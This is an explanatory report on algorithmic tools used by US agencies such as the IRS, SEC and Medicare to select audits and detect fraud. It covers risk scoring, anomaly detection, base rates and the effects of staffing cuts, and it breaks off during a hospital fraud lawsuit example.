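# Government Algorithms in Enforcement and Administration: Benefits, Opacity and the Difficulty of Outside Assessment

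## What government agencies use algorithms for

Government agencies use algorithms to choose which tax returns to audit and which workplaces to inspect, to spot unusual payments and trades, to work out benefits and debts, and to sort and draft paperwork. An algorithmic tool here means any computer procedure that an agency uses to select, score, match, calculate or draft. These tools range in complexity from fixed rules that an official could apply by hand to machine learning, in which a computer derives a formula from past data instead of following one that a person wrote.

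Agencies do much of this because they are short of staff. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, received 161.2 million individual returns for tax year 2021, the most recent year for which the legal time limit for audits has passed. According to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*, the agency had examined or was still examining about 510,000 of them, or 0.3%. The rate was 6.6% for people with incomes of $10 million or more and 0.2% for those with incomes between $25,000 and $500,000. Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older Americans, pays over 1.4 million providers for more than a billion claims a year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress.

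Workplace safety has the widest gap. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of US trade unions, calculated in 2026 that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) would need 191 years to inspect every workplace under its jurisdiction once. That figure reflects 618 federal and 1,033 state inspectors for 12 million workplaces, according to Gaulin's *Navigating the OSHA Enforcement Gap as Inspector Levels Hit Record Lows*. The AFL-CIO has an interest in more inspectors, but the Labor Department's own watchdog also found a decline, from 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 to 736 in June 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0* (2026). The tax agency also lost about 27% of its examination and collection staff between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025, according to a Treasury watchdog cited in Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement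 activity fell despite record tax collections*.

An agency that can't investigate every case has to choose which ones to pursue. It can pick at random, follow up tips, rely on its inspectors' hunches or use a computer to rank the files. *Government by Algorithm* (Engstrom, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a study for a federal body that advises on agency procedure, describes this as a basic dilemma of enforcement, since agencies have finite resources but the cost of finding and pursuing every violator is practically infinite. Officials therefore need discretion, which can hide arbitrary or politically convenient choices.

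Besides choosing targets, agencies use algorithms for a great deal of routine administration, such as calculating payments, sorting documents, answering questions and drafting letters. Engstrom and colleagues list a Social Security system that helps correct errors in disability decisions, software that codes workers' descriptions of their injuries, and chatbots for housing and immigration questions. If an algorithm picks the wrong audit target, the inquiry that follows may clear the person, whereas a mistaken benefit calculation can itself be the decision that stops someone's payments.

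Some tools serve both administration and enforcement. A Medicare trial that began in 2026 uses AI in prior authorization, the check, made before a patient receives a service, on whether Medicare will cover it. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, notes that the participating companies will be rewarded for reducing unnecessary spending. The same review thus processes a routine request and polices waste. Sorting documents can also have consequences. In one part of the US health department, two tools search job descriptions and grants for conflicts with the president's orders against diversity programs, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*.

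### Four kinds of tool

Fixed rules and data matching are the oldest and simplest algorithms that agencies use. A rule might check the arithmetic on a tax return before the agency pays a refund. Data matching compares records about the same person or firm in different databases. In the IRS's Automated Underreporter Program, a computer compares the income a taxpayer declared with the income reported by employers and other third parties, and the agency contacts the taxpayer about any discrepancy. This matching works only where a third party has reported the income. According to the IRS's *Compliance presence*, the program closed 987,460 cases in fiscal 2025, nearly twice the 497,621 audits closed that year. The matching cases brought $5.9 billion in additional assessments, or about $6,000 each, while audits led to $26.8 billion in recommended additional tax, or about $54,000 each.

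A risk score is an estimate of how likely a case is to involve a violation, or of how much money is at stake. Developers usually build one by training a model on past cases labeled with a recorded outcome, such as "fraud found". The model learns which combinations of features went with that outcome and then scores new cases. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, had to oversee the financial statements of more than 7,000 companies when Engstrom and colleagues studied it. One of its tools learned from past filings to predict possible misconduct, using indicators such as corrected earnings figures and earlier enforcement actions. Staff then considered its results alongside other material.

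Anomaly detection does not use labeled cases. It finds cases that differ from the usual pattern, such as a clinic that bills for far more hours than similar clinics. It can detect a scheme that no investigator has seen before, but an unusual case may also be lawful. In practice, agencies combine methods. The SEC's risk model, for example, was part of a dashboard of about 200 measures for detecting anomalies in company reports.

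Agencies use generative models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, mainly to summarize, draft text and answer questions. Across 11 agencies, reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025). FedScoop reported that Eric Ueland, a senior official at the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), said that in 2025 more than three quarters of the major agencies reported giving at least one big commercial chatbot to 10,000 or more employees.

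### What a flag is worth

A flag is a tool's signal that staff should review, audit or inspect a case. The likelihood that a flagged case involves a violation depends heavily on how common violations are.

Suppose an agency receives 100,000 benefit claims, of which 2% are wrongful, and its staff can review 5,000. That 2% is the base rate, the share of all cases that really involve a violation. If staff pick claims at random, they can expect to find 100 wrongful ones, which is 2% of the 5,000. With a tool that is three times as good as chance at picking out wrongful claims, they can expect to find 300.

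| | Wrongful claims | Compliant claims | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and reviewed | 300 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Not flagged | 1,700 | 93,300 | 95,000 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged cases that turn out to be violations, here 300 of 5,000, or 6%. Recall is the share of all violations that the tool flags, here 300 of 2,000, or 15%. The other 4,700 claimants under review, 94% of the total, are false positives who did nothing wrong. The agency has tripled its yield, but 1,700 wrongful claims still go through.

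Two small formulas explain the result. If a tool is *L* times as good as random choice, then

precision = *L* × base rate, and recall = *L* × share of cases reviewed.

In this example, the tool is three times as good as chance, so its precision is three times the 2% base rate, or 6%, and its recall is three times the 5% of claims reviewed, or 15%. With the same threefold improvement and a base rate of 20%, precision would be 60%, but recall would stay at 15%. Recall depends on staffing. If the agency lost 27% of its reviewers, as the IRS did with its examination and collection staff, it could review only 3,650 claims, and the tool would have to be about 4.1 times as good as chance to find the same 300 wrongful claims. Even if the tool ranked every wrongful claim first, precision could not exceed 40% with 5,000 reviews and only 2,000 wrongful claims, unless staff stopped early.

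Overall accuracy is a poor measure of usefulness here. The tool in the table classifies 93,600 of the 100,000 claims correctly, while a useless procedure that flagged nobody would classify 98,000 correctly.

Base rates vary widely, and agencies often do not know them. MedPAC gives an improper-payment rate of 6.55% for traditional Medicare in fiscal 2025. *The Feds Turn to Big Data to Fight Fraud* (Weidinger, 2026) cites a rate of 36% for the US emergency unemployment program during the pandemic. Improper payments include mistakes as well as fraud, so both figures give only a rough idea of how many claims are wrongful. If more than a third of claims in a program are bad, even random checks will find many of them, but where almost everyone complies, most of the people a good tool flags will be innocent.

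Precision is also much easier to observe than recall. The IRS had closed examinations of 498,386 individual returns for 2021, of which 65,979, or 13%, ended with no change. The rest led to changes, though a changed return may contain only an honest mistake. The agency cannot use those results to determine how many errors are in the roughly 160.7 million returns it did not examine. *Countering Fraud in Social Benefit Programmes*, from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, makes the general point that the extent of fraud is hard to measure because fraud is hidden and the data on it are unreliable.

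### How widely agencies use the tools

The first systematic count in the United States, now mainly of historical interest, dates from 2019, when Engstrom and colleagues searched public sources for machine learning at the 142 largest civilian federal agencies. They found that 64 agencies, or 45%, had planned, tried or adopted it, in a total of 157 uses. Only a third of those uses were in full operation, and about 7% of the agencies accounted for 70% of the uses. The team left out rule-based systems, so its count missed much of the older software for matching and calculation. For 61% of the uses, it could not find enough public technical detail to determine what method the agency was using.

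Federal agencies now publish annual inventories of their AI uses. For 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, five times the 2023 figure and 69% more than in 2024, according to *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington think tank Brookings. At the Justice Department, 170 of the listed uses (54%) support law enforcement, as do 86 at the Department of Homeland Security. About half of the Social Security Administration's uses support service delivery and benefits processing.

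Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) gives the exact count as 3,611 but puts the growth at 105%, because it starts from 1,757 uses in 2024, while the Brookings percentages imply about 2,100. Only 1,818 of the 3,611 were in operation or on trial. The inventory leaves out the Defense Department and parts of the intelligence community, and about 9% of its entries are tools that agencies have already retired. FedScoop also found that NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which NASA attributed to fuller reporting rather than any major change in what it does. Without NASA, the total would still have grown by about 1,000. Use is clearly rising, but neither 69% nor 105% is a reliable measure of how fast.

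Fewer uses are documented in other countries, and adoption is not universal. In July 2026, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development, which administers welfare, said that it was using no AI models or automated fraud detection to identify potential benefit fraud (*Official Information Act request*, 2026). The request had also asked about data matching and risk scoring, which the ministry did not address separately, so simpler tools may well be in use. The ministry also said it had no estimate of total fraud and misuse in the welfare system, so it would have no base rate against which to judge a tool if it bought one.

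### The case for the tools, and the worry

Supporters say algorithms save money, make decisions more consistent and improve targeting. The IRS says that advanced analytics let it identify high-risk areas of noncompliance and fraud more accurately and efficiently. SEC staff told Engstrom and colleagues that their own risk model improved the use of scarce enforcement resources. Both agencies are judging tools they chose, so their statements are weaker evidence than a measured improvement over existing practice would be. Ueland argues that AI frees government employees to handle questions that need a human. The OECD wants benefit agencies to share more data, within privacy law, and to set up specialist units to analyze it. Weidinger, of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, would extend the linking of federal data to permanent benefit programs and to the temporary ones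 that governments create in recessions. He says fraudsters and others widely abused such temporary programs during the pandemic. Officials using their discretion can treat similar violators differently, and Engstrom and colleagues think algorithmic tools hold some promise of more accurate and consistent decisions.

The same scholars are also among the most worried. Enforcement and benefit decisions involve the government's power to coerce people and to take or withhold money, and the law generally requires officials to explain such decisions. Engstrom and colleagues point out that even the engineers who built them cannot fully explain many advanced models. Brookings notes that an administrator can trace an odd result from an ordinary database query step by step, but may be unable to explain or reproduce an AI system's suggestion to deny a benefit or investigate someone. *AI's growing role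 in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reports similar fears that using AI to write regulations could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, objects to how agencies decide which tools need safeguards. The current "high-impact" category covers AI that serves as the "principal basis" for a decision, which she told FedScoop can be very hard to determine when a tool informs a human official. She would instead ask whether the tool is part of the decision. Even within the narrower category, which held 445 uses in 2025, Brookings found that more than 85% of those in operation lacked some of the required information about how the agency was limiting the risks.

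## Risk scores that rank cases for audit or inspection

Training a risk-scoring model on labeled past cases, meaning cases with known answers, is called supervised learning. The IRS has used models of this general kind to help choose audits since the 1970s, according to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn and colleagues, 2022).

### From past cases to a ranked list

For a tax agency, the process looks roughly like this:

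1. Analysts gather returns that the agency has already audited and give each one a label, such as "understated tax by more than $200" or "did not".
2. They choose the features that the model can use, such as income and deductions. The agency has to know these before it decides whom to audit, so Black and colleagues used the income people had reported, not the corrected figure from the audit.
3. A computer fits a model to most of the past returns. The analysts keep the rest back to test it (a quarter of them, in Black and colleagues' study).
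4. The model gives each new return a score.
5. The agency sorts the new returns from the highest score to the lowest.
6. Managers draw a cut-off at the point where they run out of staff.
7. Employees review the returns above the cut-off and audit them.
8. The results become new labels, and the analysts retrain the model.

The cut-off usually depends on how many cases an agency can audit, not on whether a violation is more likely than not. In Black and colleagues' study, the models predicted errors on far more returns than the IRS could audit, so the team took only the top 0.644%, or about 1.1 million returns a year, which matched the average share that the IRS audited between 2010 and 2014. Selection depends on the order of the scores, so the IRS would still audit the same people if a model overstated every probability by half.

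### Two tools at the SEC

Corporate Issuer Risk Assessment (CIRA) helps SEC staff decide which companies' accounts to examine more closely. It grew out of academic research on accruals, the accounting entries that record income and costs before or after the cash changes hands. Managers have some discretion over these entries, so unusual ones can indicate that a company is manipulating its reported profits. According to *Has Big Data Made Us Lazy?*, a 2016 talk by the SEC economist Scott Bauguess, CIRA then relied on classical statistics, which economists and accountants had designed with enforcement staff. It gave staff more than 230 metrics on subjects such as tax treatment, auditor activity and suspiciously smooth earnings.

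By 2020 the dashboard had some 200 metrics and a machine learning component. Engstrom and colleagues identify this component as a random forest, a large collection of decision trees. Each tree is a series of questions that the computer picks because the answers separate past violators from everyone else.

Suppose an agency has one past filing from each of 1,000 companies, 40 of which it later took action against. The computer might find that 100 of the companies had restated their earnings (corrected figures they had already published), and that these 100 included 20 of the 40 violators. Of the 100, perhaps 30 had also changed auditors, and 15 of those 30 were violators. This tree would give a new company that has restated its earnings and changed auditors a score of 50%. A company that has not restated its earnings would get about 2%, since only 20 of the other 900 companies were violators.

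With a group as small as 30 companies, a single tree's prediction can easily reflect a coincidence rather than a real pattern. A random forest therefore combines hundreds of trees, each built from a different random sample of the past filings, with a random selection of features available at each step. The company's final score is the average of the trees' predictions. Averaging makes the predictions steadier, but it also means that no single list of questions explains the score.

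Two of the indicators behind the CIRA model's predictions, restatements and past enforcement actions, are imperfect measures of fraud. A company may restate its earnings because of an honest mistake, and enforcement actions cover only the misconduct that the SEC found and chose to pursue.

The Form ADV Fraud Predictor analyzes filings by investment advisers. Advisers who manage more than $25 million must file Form ADV every year, with details of their business, clients, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. Much of this is free text, so the tool first has to turn words into numbers. Software converts the forms into plain text, and a technique called latent Dirichlet allocation groups words that tend to appear together into topics, which nobody has to specify in advance. It then calculates how much of each filing belongs to each topic.

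A random forest then sorts current advisers into high, medium and low priority. Its features include the topics and information that SEC staff collected in interviews and site visits, and its labels come from past advisers whom the SEC referred to its enforcement arm. Staff receive the high-priority cases along with a rough measure of which features mattered most.

Bauguess (2017), in *The Role of Big Data, Machine Learning, and AI in Assessing Risks*, described an adviser model that had the same two stages and also counted the negative financial terms in each filing. When SEC staff tested it on past cases, it was five times better than random choice at finding language that could merit a referral to enforcement. The practical value of that improvement depends on the share of all advisers who merited a referral, which Bauguess did not give. If it were 2%, only 10% of flagged advisers would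 merit one. The test's target was also a referral, not proven fraud, so it partly measured how well the model predicted SEC staff's judgment.

Bauguess acknowledged that warning signs often have innocent explanations, and said that a prediction should never be the sole basis for an enforcement action. In his earlier talk, he noted that a high-risk classification generally does not point to any particular act, so the reviewer still has to find out what, if anything, the adviser did. To bring a securities fraud case, the SEC needs evidence of intent and of a material deception connected with the purchase or sale of securities. A score can be more useful when staff already have something specific to check. For example, an investigator who receives a tip about a company can look at the company's risk measures for signs that support the allegation.

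### What the SEC uses now

The SEC still uses machine learning for this kind of work, though recent accounts have much less technical detail. *Artificial Intelligence and Regulatory Enforcement* (Karanicolas, 2024) cites the SEC's tools for identifying suspicious filings and insider trading as a current example. GAO reported in 2025 that the SEC and the Federal Reserve had more AI activities under way than the other federal financial regulators it examined. SEC officials said specialists review the trades that AI tools flag before deciding whether to investigate further. As of December 2024, none of these regulators was using generative AI to supervise firms or markets.

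The SEC has since expanded its AI program. According to its page on AI (2024, updated in October 2026), it set up a task force in August 2025 and has published an inventory of that year's uses. Slides by Gerig list a tool that summarizes public comment letters, and put the flow of filings at more than 4,500 a day. The trade publication PYMNTS, in *CFOs' Old Controls Face an SEC Armed With AI* (2026), reports that analytics and AI are changing how regulators police corporate financial reporting.

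It is harder to tell whether the two random forests are still running in the form that Engstrom and colleagues described. *OMB Memorandum M-25-21 Compliance Plan* (Szczepanik, 2025) sets out the SEC's rules for AI but does not name the models that rank companies or advisers. Under the plan, SEC divisions can ask to leave a use out of the public inventory if disclosure would conflict with the law or government-wide policy. Readers who search for these documents may also find AI called "super intelligence", or SI, a term that an executive order of September 29, 2026 directs federal agencies to use, according to *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* (Hunter, 2026).

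### Choosing what to predict

Before anyone can fit a model, someone has to decide what it should predict. That choice determines who gets audited, though it can look like a technical detail.

| | Return A | Return B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an error | 80% | 20% |
| Size of the error, if there is one | $1,000 | $10,000 |
| Expected error | $800 | $2,000 |

A model that predicts whether a return contains an error (classification) ranks A first, while a model that predicts the amount of money at stake (regression) ranks B first. Both models could be perfectly accurate. If the agency audited 100 returns like A, it could expect to find 80 errors worth $80,000 in total, and to audit 20 people whose returns were correct. If it audited 100 returns like B, it could expect to find only 20 errors, worth $200,000 in total, and to audit 80 people whose returns were correct.

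The cost of an audit can reverse the order again. Suppose the agency can check return A by letter for $100, while return B needs a $1,000 visit from an examiner. With a budget of $10,000, it could check 100 returns like A and find $80,000, or 10 returns like B and find $20,000.

The right ranking depends on whether the agency most wants to raise money, catch as many violators as possible, or avoid bothering people who did nothing wrong, so more data would not settle the choice. The agency might also want to deter small errors, which it would do badly if it audited only large ones.

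### How the target changes who gets audited

Black and colleagues worked with the Treasury Department and the IRS to see how much this choice matters in practice. Their main data came from about 71,900 audits from 2010 to 2014 for which the IRS had picked taxpayers by a form of random sampling, so they could estimate how common errors were among all taxpayers, including the kinds the IRS rarely audits. They also had records of about 791,900 ordinary audits for 2014, which showed whom the IRS actually chose.

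In the random audits, the share of people who understated their tax by at least $200 rose with income, and the average understatement was largest among the top tenth of earners. Yet in 2014 the IRS audited the lowest earners at a higher rate than any other group except people with incomes of nearly $1 million.

The team then trained several models and used each to select 0.644% of taxpayers. One used linear discriminant analysis, a simple method that adds up weighted features and resembles what the IRS has historically used. The others used random forests and gradient boosting, which builds decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. The table gives estimated yearly results for the whole country for each model and for a hypothetical "oracle" that selects taxpayers based on how much each had actually understated.

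| Model | What it predicted | Understated tax found | Audits with no significant error | Cost to the IRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear discriminant analysis | Yes or no | $6.07 billion | 12.8% | $0.21 billion |
| Random forest | Yes or no | $3.05 billion | 3.5% | $0.08 billion |
| Gradient boosting | Yes or no | $4.05 billion | 4.2% | $0.08 billion |
| Random forest | Dollar amount | $10.22 billion | 23.3% | $0.50 billion |
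| Gradient boosting | Dollar amount | $10.20 billion | 20.0% | $0.50 billion |
| Oracle | Known in advance | $29.40 billion | 0% | $0.33 billion |

Among the yes-or-no models, the more advanced ones were much better at picking people with errors, but they found less money than the simple one. The random forest selected nobody from the top 20% of earners. Black and colleagues think this happened because errors by high earners are harder to predict. A model designed to find errors as reliably as possible will favor people whose errors are small but predictable.

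When the team switched the target to dollars, audits moved strongly toward high earners, and the pattern across incomes became close to the oracle's. With the random forest, audits found more than three times as much money. But by the team's figures, the number of people audited each year without a significant error would also rise, from about 39,000 to about 262,000.

Another way to change who gets audited is to keep the yes-or-no target and force the model to treat income groups more equally, but this worked poorly. When the team trained the random forest to give people with errors the same chance of selection at every income level, the selected audits yielded only $0.69 billion. Training it to select every income group at the same rate yielded $2.75 billion, but audit rates were still unequal once the team applied the cut-off. Directly requiring that audit rates never fall as income rises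 reduced the yield by only about $50 million, but the total was still $3 billion, far below the $10 billion from predicting dollars.

All of these results assume that the IRS can carry out a fixed number of audits, whatever they cost. But an audit in the top income group can cost 41 times as much as the cheapest kind, which the IRS conducts by mail. When the team instead set a budget of $125 million and chose returns by expected payoff per dollar, nearly all the audits fell on lower earners, whichever model it used. Mail audits are cheap partly because the IRS treats a failure to reply as an admission of noncompliance. The team cites an earlier study of mail audits of the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers, which found that up to 75% of the people audited were ruled noncompliant because they did not respond, their mail was undeliverable or their response was insufficient.

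These findings do not prove that the IRS's own model caused the high audit rate among low earners. The team had no access to that model, and the simple one they used in its place selected more high earners than low earners. They suspect that other policy choices, including the use of cheap mail audits, explain the pattern. Their data probably understate evasion by high earners, since earlier research found that random audits miss some of it. They counted costs to the IRS but not to taxpayers, and did not estimate how much each set of audits would deter others from cheating. Still, every model in the comparison used the same kind of data and the same number of audits, so the gap between $3 billion and $10 billion is good evidence that the choice of target can matter more than the sophistication of the method.

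### Where the pipeline breaks

Violators change their tactics. Engstrom and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to recognize the series of transactions behind an illegal tax shelter. Once the IRS starts pursuing that shelter, taxpayers and their advisers move on to new ones, which the model will catch only if they look enough like the old one. Engstrom and colleagues recommend that agencies regularly update their models with random samples that include both problematic and unproblematic cases, because the models may otherwise focus on old schemes.

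SEC staff ran into a related problem in an early experiment with text analysis, which tested whether company filings could have given early warning of the risks from credit default swaps. These contracts pay out if a borrower defaults, and they played a part in the 2008 financial crisis. According to Bauguess, three banks were the first to mention them in annual reports, in 1998, and more than 100 companies had done so by 2004. The big increase came only in 2009, when the crisis was well under way. Even an earlier increase would have been useful only to someone who already knew to look for it.

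A model can also reflect an agency's past choices about whom to examine rather than who breaks the law. If examiners have mostly visited small advisers, most of the known violators will be small advisers, and examiners who follow the model will return to them. Engstrom and colleagues warn that such a model may reproduce the quirks of individual investigators instead of giving a fuller picture of noncompliance. Black and colleagues could largely avoid this problem because they had data from random audits, but the SEC's adviser tool learned from cases that staff had chosen.

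Agencies also change their views on which violations are worth pursuing. The SEC's present leadership believes that some earlier enforcement actions misapplied securities law and wasted resources on conduct that did little harm to investors, according to Private Equity Law Report's *SEC's Latest Enforcement Results and Budget Request Affirm Focus on Fraud*. A model trained on those actions would keep flagging conduct the agency no longer wants to pursue. Retraining on newer cases would help, but there are fewer of them. The SEC brought 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, continuing a decline, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026).

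Finally, the score needed to trigger an audit depends on the agency's budget. Black and colleagues note that the IRS audited about 1% of individual returns in 2010 and 0.5% in 2016. If the agency had selected purely by score, it would have audited a return ranked 0.8% from the top in 2010 but not in 2016, even if nothing about the return had changed. The SEC faces smaller changes of the same kind. The president's budget would cut its spending on examinations by $3 million in fiscal 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Plan Lowers SEC Exam Funding, Pitches CFTC Fee Offsets* (2026). A lawyer quoted in Holland & Knight's *SEC Asks Congress for 11% Budget Cut* (2026) says the SEC already has more registered firms than its staff can cover, and expects that newly registered advisers may wait longer for a review.

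Cuts also fall unevenly across the ranking. Between 2010 and 2019, the IRS lost 15% of the examiners who handle audits by mail, but 25% to 40% of those who conduct them in person, the method it uses more often for high earners. For people earning $1 million to $5 million, the audit rate fell from about 8% in 2010 to 2.2% in 2016. This drop also left the agency with fewer new labels from the group whose errors were already hardest for Black and colleagues' yes-or-no models to predict.

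## Anomaly detection without known violations

Supervised learning needs examples of past violations, and agencies have found very few for some kinds of misconduct, such as insider trading (trading on important information that is not yet public). Engstrom and colleagues note that the SEC cannot easily identify every violation in its past data and can never know how many it missed.

Medicare has the same problem. When Engstrom and colleagues interviewed an official there in 2019, its fraud detection system appeared to learn from claims that had led to successful action against a provider. Suppose 1,000 past claims were fraudulent, but investigators proved only 50. If analysts label all the other claims honest, the model will learn from data in which 950 fraudulent claims are marked as honest.

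Anomaly detection avoids this problem because it doesn't need labels. Analysts define a group of ordinary cases, and a computer finds the cases that differ most from it.

### How ARTEMIS compares traders

The SEC built two tools of this kind to detect insider trading. The Advanced Relational Trading Enforcement Metrics Investigation System (ARTEMIS) is for finding repeat offenders, and the Abnormal Trading and Link Analysis System (ATLAS) is for finding first-time offenders, who are reportedly harder to identify. Engstrom and colleagues described both in 2020, and the SEC may have changed them since.

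The ARTEMIS process starts with company news and involves staff at several points:

1. Companies must file a form called an 8-K when something important happens between their regular reports. SEC software counts the words in each form and sorts the forms by subject, such as the dismissal of a chief executive or a decision on a new drug.
2. A model trained on labeled filings picks out events and market movements that may deserve investigation.
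3. An examiner reviews the results and decides whether someone may have traded on the news in advance.
4. If so, staff choose a security and a period, work out which brokers handled the trades, and request full trading records, known as bluesheets.
5. ARTEMIS compares each trader's behavior with that trader's own history and with every bluesheet the SEC has previously requested.

Both comparisons in the last step are useful. If someone who normally buys $5,000 of shares in large companies suddenly buys $200,000 of options in a small drug maker, the trade is unusual for them, even if hedge funds make such trades every day. But someone who has traded on tips for years may look consistent with their own history, so the SEC also needs to compare them with other people.

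The traders used for comparison are not typical. Staff request bluesheets only when they already suspect something, so the records cover a small fraction of the market and reflect the staff's assumptions about where misconduct occurs. If insider trading is more common in these records than in the market as a whole, it will look more normal than it should.

Engstrom and colleagues expected the consolidated audit trail, a new database, to help substantially if the SEC connected its tools to it. The SEC approved the plan for the database in 2016, and the finished system was supposed to collect about 58 billion trading records a day. The database ARTEMIS used held just over six billion records in total.

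### ATLAS and the one-class boundary

ATLAS also uses bluesheets. Staff used what they knew about insider trading to design about half a dozen features that describe each trade. They divide the traders into those who lost money and those who made money. A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around the losers, and the SEC treats winners who fall outside it as suspicious. People with inside information usually make money, so the losers should mostly be ordinary traders, and honest winners should behave much like them.

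In the standard version of the method, a trader with features *x* gets the score

*s*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ *k*(*x*, *xᵢ*),

and the tool flags the trader if *s*(*x*) is below a cut-off, ρ. Each *xᵢ* is one of the *n* losing traders. The function *k* measures similarity. A common choice is exp(−γ‖*x* − *xᵢ*‖²), which is 1 for identical traders and approaches 0 as they become more different, at a speed that depends on γ. The weights αᵢ add up to 1, and the computer chooses them to make ΣΣ αᵢαⱼ*k*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*) as small as possible. No weight can be negative or exceed 1/(ν*n*), where ν is a number the analyst sets. At most a share ν of the losers will end up outside the boundary. Losers well inside it get a weight of zero, so only those at the edge or beyond it affect the score.

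Suppose the only feature is the size of a trade relative to the trader's usual size, and three losers traded 1, 2 and 3 times their usual amount. With γ = 0.5 and a small ν, the first and third losers each get a weight of one half, the second gets zero, and the cut-off is about 0.57.

| Winner's trade, compared with usual size | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.60 | Not flagged |
| 6 times | 0.01 | Flagged |
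| 0.5 times | 0.46 | Flagged |

The second winner may deserve a closer look. The third bought only half as much as usual, which someone with a valuable secret would be unlikely to do. The formula selected the third anyway because it measures distance from usual behavior, not whether that behavior suggests guilt.

The choice of ν also affects how many honest people the tool flags. If ν is 1% and honest winners behave exactly like losers, about 1% of honest winners will still fall outside the boundary.

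Honest winners may behave quite differently from losers. People who buy a share before good news profit at the sellers' expense. A seller might be a retiree who needs cash and a buyer might be a speculator, so the boundary could separate two kinds of lawful trader. A fund that is good at researching takeover targets will also tend to buy more shares before takeovers than the losers do.

The assumption can fail in the other direction too. Some insiders lose money because a tip was wrong or the price already reflected the news. Their trades become part of the SEC's picture of normal behavior, which makes similar trades by successful insiders harder to detect. An insider who makes small, ordinary-looking trades may never fall outside the boundary.

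### What the backtest could not show

When the SEC tested ATLAS on past cases, its models could identify all or nearly all proven instances of insider trading. This is encouraging, since a tool that missed most known cases would be of little use. But the test included no honest traders, so it did not measure how many of them the tool would flag, and even a tool that flagged everyone would have achieved a perfect result.

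Suppose there are a million cases, of which 1 in 1,000 is a violation. The table compares two detectors that both catch 90% of violations. The first flags 1% of honest cases, and the second flags 20%.

| | Violations flagged | Honest cases flagged | Total flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 1% of honest cases | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 8.3% |
| Flags 20% of honest cases | 900 | 199,800 | 200,700 | 0.4% |

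On a backtest that used only proven violations, both detectors would score 90%. Yet about 92% of the cases flagged by even the better one would be honest, because honest cases outnumber violations 999 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct, it could flag only about 0.09% of honest cases.

A precision of 8.3% is still 83 times better than picking cases at random. A system with that precision could be well worth using if staff can clear an honest person with a quick look at the file, but it would be much harder to justify if a flag froze someone's income.

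The backtest probably also overstates how many violations ATLAS would catch. Proven cases are the ones investigators found, and the violations they missed may look different. Engstrom and colleagues say the SEC's tests fell short of rigorous benchmarking, in which staff would investigate a random set of cases by traditional methods and compare the results with the tool's. Random audits can provide a similar check in other programs.

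### Comparing medical providers with their peers

Medicare investigators often look for providers whose billing differs from that of similar providers. They used to extrapolate from a sample of a provider's claims, but can now compare all of the provider's claims with those of its peers, according to Physicians Practice's *DOJ's new fraud detection center makes your billing data the starting point* (2026).

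Deciding who counts as a peer is the hard part. A cancer center will look very expensive next to a small rural hospital even if both bill correctly. *Unsupervised Machine Learning for Explainable Health Care Fraud Detection* (Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu, 2022) presents a research method meant to solve this problem for hospitals. It is not a government tool, but it shows in detail how such a comparison can work.

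Medicare pays hospitals a fixed amount for each stay, based on the billing group that the patient's diagnoses and procedures fall into. A hospital can therefore earn more by recording patients as sicker than they are, a practice known as upcoding. The researchers used 11.2 million claims from 2017 and described each hospital by the broad kinds of illness it treated or by its patients' chronic conditions. They avoided using exact billing groups to choose peers because a dishonest hospital would manipulate those groups.

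They then measured the distance between each pair of hospitals, *j* and *k*, as

*d* = (1/√2) × ‖√*vⱼ* − √*vₖ*‖,

where *vⱼ* and *vₖ* are lists of the share of cases in each category. If half of one hospital's cases are heart problems and half are digestive problems, its distance from a hospital with a 60–40 split is 0.07. Its distance from a hospital with a 5–95 split is 0.39. Each hospital's peers are the ones that are similar enough, however many there are, since a fixed number could bring in poor matches. The researchers averaged the peers' billing patterns, giving more weight to closer matches and to hospitals with more claims, and looked for hospitals whose own pattern cost Medicare more.

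For example, suppose a hospital puts 40% of its patients in a $12,000 billing group and the rest in an $8,000 group, while its peers put only 25% in the $12,000 group. The extra 15% raises Medicare's average payment to the hospital by $600 per patient.

The full method used two other detectors. One estimated how much more each hospital cost than expected, given its patients' locations and previous five years of medical history. The other searched for rare patterns of diagnosis and procedure codes. The researchers combined the rankings by instant-runoff voting. Of the 50 hospitals ranked most suspicious, 21 (42%) had appeared in Justice Department press releases about fraud, compared with about 5% of hospitals nationwide.

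Shekhar and colleagues argue that the other 29 are not necessarily false positives, because the department can't pursue every case. That is fair, but nobody has shown that they are violators either. A press release about, say, illegal payments for referrals also doesn't confirm that a hospital's unusual billing was fraudulent. The result is good evidence that the ranking is better than chance, but it doesn't establish the method's precision.

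### Unusual but lawful, common but fraudulent

A lawsuit against Baylor Scott & White Health, a Texas hospital network, shows that an outlier can have an innocent explanation. The company Integra Med Analytics sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private parties sue on the government's behalf over fraudulent claims. It had found that Baylor recorded three serious conditions, including severe malnutrition, much more often than other hospitals. The company said that patient characteristics, local demographics, individual doctors and regional differences could not explain the gap, and alleged $61.8 million in fraudulent claims.

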